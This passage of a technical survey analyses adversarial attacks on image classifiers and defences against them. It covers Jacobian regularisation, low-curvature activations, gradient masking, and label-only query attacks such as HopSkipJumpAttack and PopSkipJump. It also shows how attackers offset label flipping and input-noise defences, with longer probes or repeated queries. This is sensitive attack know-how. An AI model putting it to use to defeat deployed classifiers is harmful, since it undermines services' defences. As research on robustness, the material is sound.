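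D ≥ (smallest score gap) / (√2 ‖J‖),

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. Curvature does not appear.

Shrinking J is not enough, because halving all the scores halves both J and the gaps between scores but leaves the boundary where it was. The ordinary loss has to keep the gaps large, and on the MNIST digits it only partly did. The penalty reduced the average ‖J‖ by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.032, but the perturbation needed to change the label grew by a factor of only 1.7, from 21% to 34% of the image's length. If the first-order formula is roughly accurate, the score gaps must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

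On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the required perturbation from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's length, with no loss of accuracy on unmodified images. Adversarial training alone raised it only to 1.23%, and combining the two raised it to 6.0%. The comparison probably understates the benefit of adversarial training, because the version tested follows an early method that appears to use one-step attacks, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that training on such attacks does not make a network robust. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested their networks only with three early white-box attacks that follow gradients, so the measured perturbations may be larger than an attacker needs.

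Their argument that the penalty also makes the boundary's curvature less positive doesn't hold up. It replaces the Hessian of each class score with the outer product of the score's gradient with itself, which is a common approximation for the Hessian of a loss but not of a score. A linear score has a Hessian of zero, but the approximation gives it a positive eigenvalue. The argument then bounds the result from above by ‖J‖² times the squared length of the image, and a smaller upper bound doesn't mean that the curvature is smaller. A smaller gradient with a similar score gap is enough to explain the measured gain in distance, without any change in curvature.

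### Smoother activation functions

A network's curvature also depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. In a two-layer network, the Hessian of the output is a weighted sum of the activation's second derivatives. Singla, Singla and colleagues (*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021) therefore expected activations with small second derivatives to make networks more robust. They trained 18-layer networks adversarially and found that activations with larger second derivatives produced larger Hessian eigenvalues at test images.

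Robustness did not follow the same pattern. One experiment used the function x · sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2. The table gives the accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at the end of training.

| β | Largest second derivative | Attacked training images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
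| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

When the activation's curvature increased twentyfold, accuracy on test images rose by 5 points. Low curvature reduced overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it did so by lowering training accuracy. It helped more on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, where the smoothest standard activation ended training with a robust test accuracy of 24.3%, compared with 18.8% for rectified linear units. But when training stopped at the best point for each, both reached about 26%.

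Singla and colleagues rely on the 2018 theorem, which compares losses with the same gradient and the same gap t. Changing the activation changes the gradient and the gap as well as the curvature, and a more flexible network may have larger gaps. Low curvature also does not guarantee a distant boundary, since a linear classifier has no curvature and its boundary can still be very close to its inputs.

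### Whether a flatter boundary helps the attacker

Adversarial training appears to make gradient estimation easier for a label-only attacker by flattening the boundary. On a flatter boundary, long probes lose less of their signal, and a normal measured at one point stays useful further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar effect in white-box attacks. With pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After adversarial fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. A single gradient had become almost as useful as 20, but the attacks succeeded less often because the boundary was further away.

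For a label-only attack, the growth in D, the distance to the boundary, should usually matter more. On a flat boundary, the perturbation after a given number of queries is a fixed multiple of D, so doubling D doubles the perturbation. While the perturbation is still well above D, the attacker needs twice the cosine, and so four times as many probes, to bring it back to its old length. By the same rule, if Jacobian regularisation increases D by a factor of 2.8, as it did on CIFAR-10, the attacker would need about eight times as many probes. If D exceeds the allowed perturbation, the attack fails however accurate the gradient estimate is.

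The attacker's gain from flattening is harder to measure. Curvature has little effect on HopSkipJumpAttack's short probes, but the attack's perturbation on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was 2.4 times longer than the flat model predicted, perhaps because the boundary changes direction as the attack moves toward the image. If flattening removed all of that excess, D would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 to cancel the attacker's gain at that stage. A direct test would compare the cosine between the estimated and true normals on an ordinary and an adversarially trained copy of the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report attack success instead, so their results don't show how much easier the estimate becomes.

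### When gradients mislead but the boundary stays close

Some defences, known as gradient masking, weaken white-box attacks without moving the boundary. Suppose a network multiplies all its scores by 100. No label changes, but S at a typical image might go from −2 to −200. The gradient of the loss contains the factor q, which is now about 10⁻⁸⁷ and rounds to zero in single precision. An attack that follows the loss gradient then has no direction to move in, but a label-only attack still gets the same answers as before.

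The 2019 paper "HopSkipJumpAttack" tests its attack on three defended networks for MNIST digits. The first defence, defensive distillation, masks gradients by training one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. The second, region-based classification, takes a majority vote over random points in a small cube around the input. The third is adversarial training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

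| Defence | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 1,000 | 86% |
| Distillation | 50,000 | 99% |
| Region-based classification | 2,000 | 82% |
| Adversarial training | 50,000 | 11% |

Only adversarial training offered much protection, which is consistent with its moving the boundary rather than hiding the gradient. A standard white-box attack succeeded on 7.4% of images against the adversarially trained network, fewer than the label-only attack, so the protection did not come from withholding gradient information. However, the latent-space attack that Khine and colleagues published in 2026 still succeeded against adversarially trained networks.

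The earlier test with binarised digits separates the two aims even more clearly, because that classifier has no useful gradient at any threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of adversarial examples were within a length of 3 after 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, the median took 3,000 queries to reach that length, and a 99% success rate took 25,000. The threshold determines how far away the boundary is. A perturbation of length 3 would be enough to raise all 784 pixels in an image from black to 0.1, but only 36 of them from black to 0.5.

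A common check for gradient masking is to run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. If it finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, the gradients are misleading. CURE passed this check. On the wide network, accuracy was 41.1% under a 100-step gradient attack and 44.5% under an attack that estimated gradients from changes in the scores.

### Random labels

A service can also make its answers unreliable. If it flips each label independently with probability p, the average signed probe shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, as in the earlier formula for noisy classifiers. The scatter stays the same, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes to restore the cosine: 1.6 times as many at p = 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. Even doubling the number of probes needed takes p = 15%, at which the service answers about one in seven ordinary queries wrongly.

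Flipped labels disrupt bisection more than the gradient estimate, since a single wrong answer can leave the attacker far from the boundary. For a digit with 784 pixels, HopSkipJumpAttack's bisection takes about 15 queries, so with 5% of labels flipped, more than half of all bisections contain an error. In an MNIST test by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, flips at this rate made the attack's median perturbation nearly four times as long. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer almost undid this increase at 5%, but at 10% the perturbation was still twice its original length.

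The PopSkipJump attack instead assumes that the probability of each label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. It keeps a probability distribution over the curve's centre, its steepness and the background noise, and sends each query where the answer should be most informative. The search stops when another query would save less than one probe in the gradient estimate. The attack then sends as many probes as the cosine formula requires to match the accuracy expected without noise. With 10% of labels flipped, its median perturbation was the same as without noise.

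Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried four other sources of randomness: sampling the label from the network's probabilities, switching off random units, adding Gaussian noise to the input, and randomly cropping and resizing the image. The perturbation after a given number of rounds hardly depended on the type or amount of noise. They conclude that such defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. This is true of the final distance, but at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries. A service can also limit B by detecting near-identical queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) often detected them after two to six.

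In a test on 100 digits and 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, PopSkipJump's final perturbations were about as small as those of a version that used the true gradient at every step. For images this small, with enough queries, errors in the estimated normal evidently have little effect on the size of the final perturbation.

### Noise in the input

Adding noise to the input concentrates the wrong answers near the boundary, where they harm ordinary users least. Suppose the service adds a random Gaussian vector of typical length N to each query. On a flat boundary, the label then gives the sign of the sum of the probe's and the noise's normal components. When B is small, the cosine falls by a factor of about 1/√(1 + (N/δ)²), so the attacker needs 1 + (N/δ)² times as many probes. If N equals δ, 25% of the labels are wrong, but the attacker needs only twice as many probes, compared with four times as many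 if 25% of the labels were flipped at random. This is because the wrong labels mostly belong to probes that barely moved along the normal and carried little information.

Tiny probes fail against this defence because they make the ratio N/δ very large. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per colour value has a length N of about 1.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. At a distance of 1 from the original image, HopSkipJumpAttack's recommended radius δ is 0.0003, so by the formula it needs about 12 million times as many probes. PopSkipJump's radius at the same distance is 0.55, so it needs only five times as many. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJumpAttack with repeated queries performed much better when they gave it the longer probes.

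The same noise hardly affects a white-box attacker. It moves an input by only about 0.02 along the normal, so an adversarial example a few hundredths beyond the boundary usually keeps its wrong label. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that noise too weak to stop white-box attacks is surprisingly effective against query-based ones.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier work overestimated how well small noise defends a classifier, because attackers can respond with longer probes. The paper mainly studies score-based attacks. If r is the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe size, its bound on the number of queries grows as (r + 0.71)². For a linear S, a direct calculation gives a factor of 1 + 2r², which also grows quadratically when r is large. Longer probes reduce r, but they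 also make the gradient estimate less accurate if S is curved. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES, a gradient-estimating attack, from 5% to 23%.

Attackers can also repeat each query and average the scores. For a linear S, an attack with M repeats needs M + 2r² times as many queries in total as it would without noise, so new probes are always a better use of queries than repeats. In one test r was 20, and by this formula ten repeats would raise the total by only about 1%. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, ten repeats reduced NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 44% and raised it slightly on ImageNet. Repeats helped more with Square, which tries random square patches and keeps those that lower the score, because each of its decisions depends on a single comparison. Its failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 12%.

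Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attacker's error, and some of its terms remain however many repeats there are. An upper bound can't show that an attack must fail, though, and these terms vanish if S is locally linear.

For a wide CIFAR-10 network, they tuned the attacks' probe sizes and repeats against each defence. No value could change by more than 0.05.

| Defence | Accuracy, unmodified images | NES fails | Square fails |
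|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 12% |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% | 52% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 84% | 73% |

Noise alone gave little protection at the level an unprepared network could tolerate. Adversarial training protected more but reduced accuracy more, and combining the two gave the most protection. On a flat boundary, a label-only attacker needs four times as many probes if D doubles, and eight times as many if the noise is also as long as the probe. The attacker can offset part of the increase due to noise by using longer probes, which is easier on the flatter boundary of an adversarially trained network.
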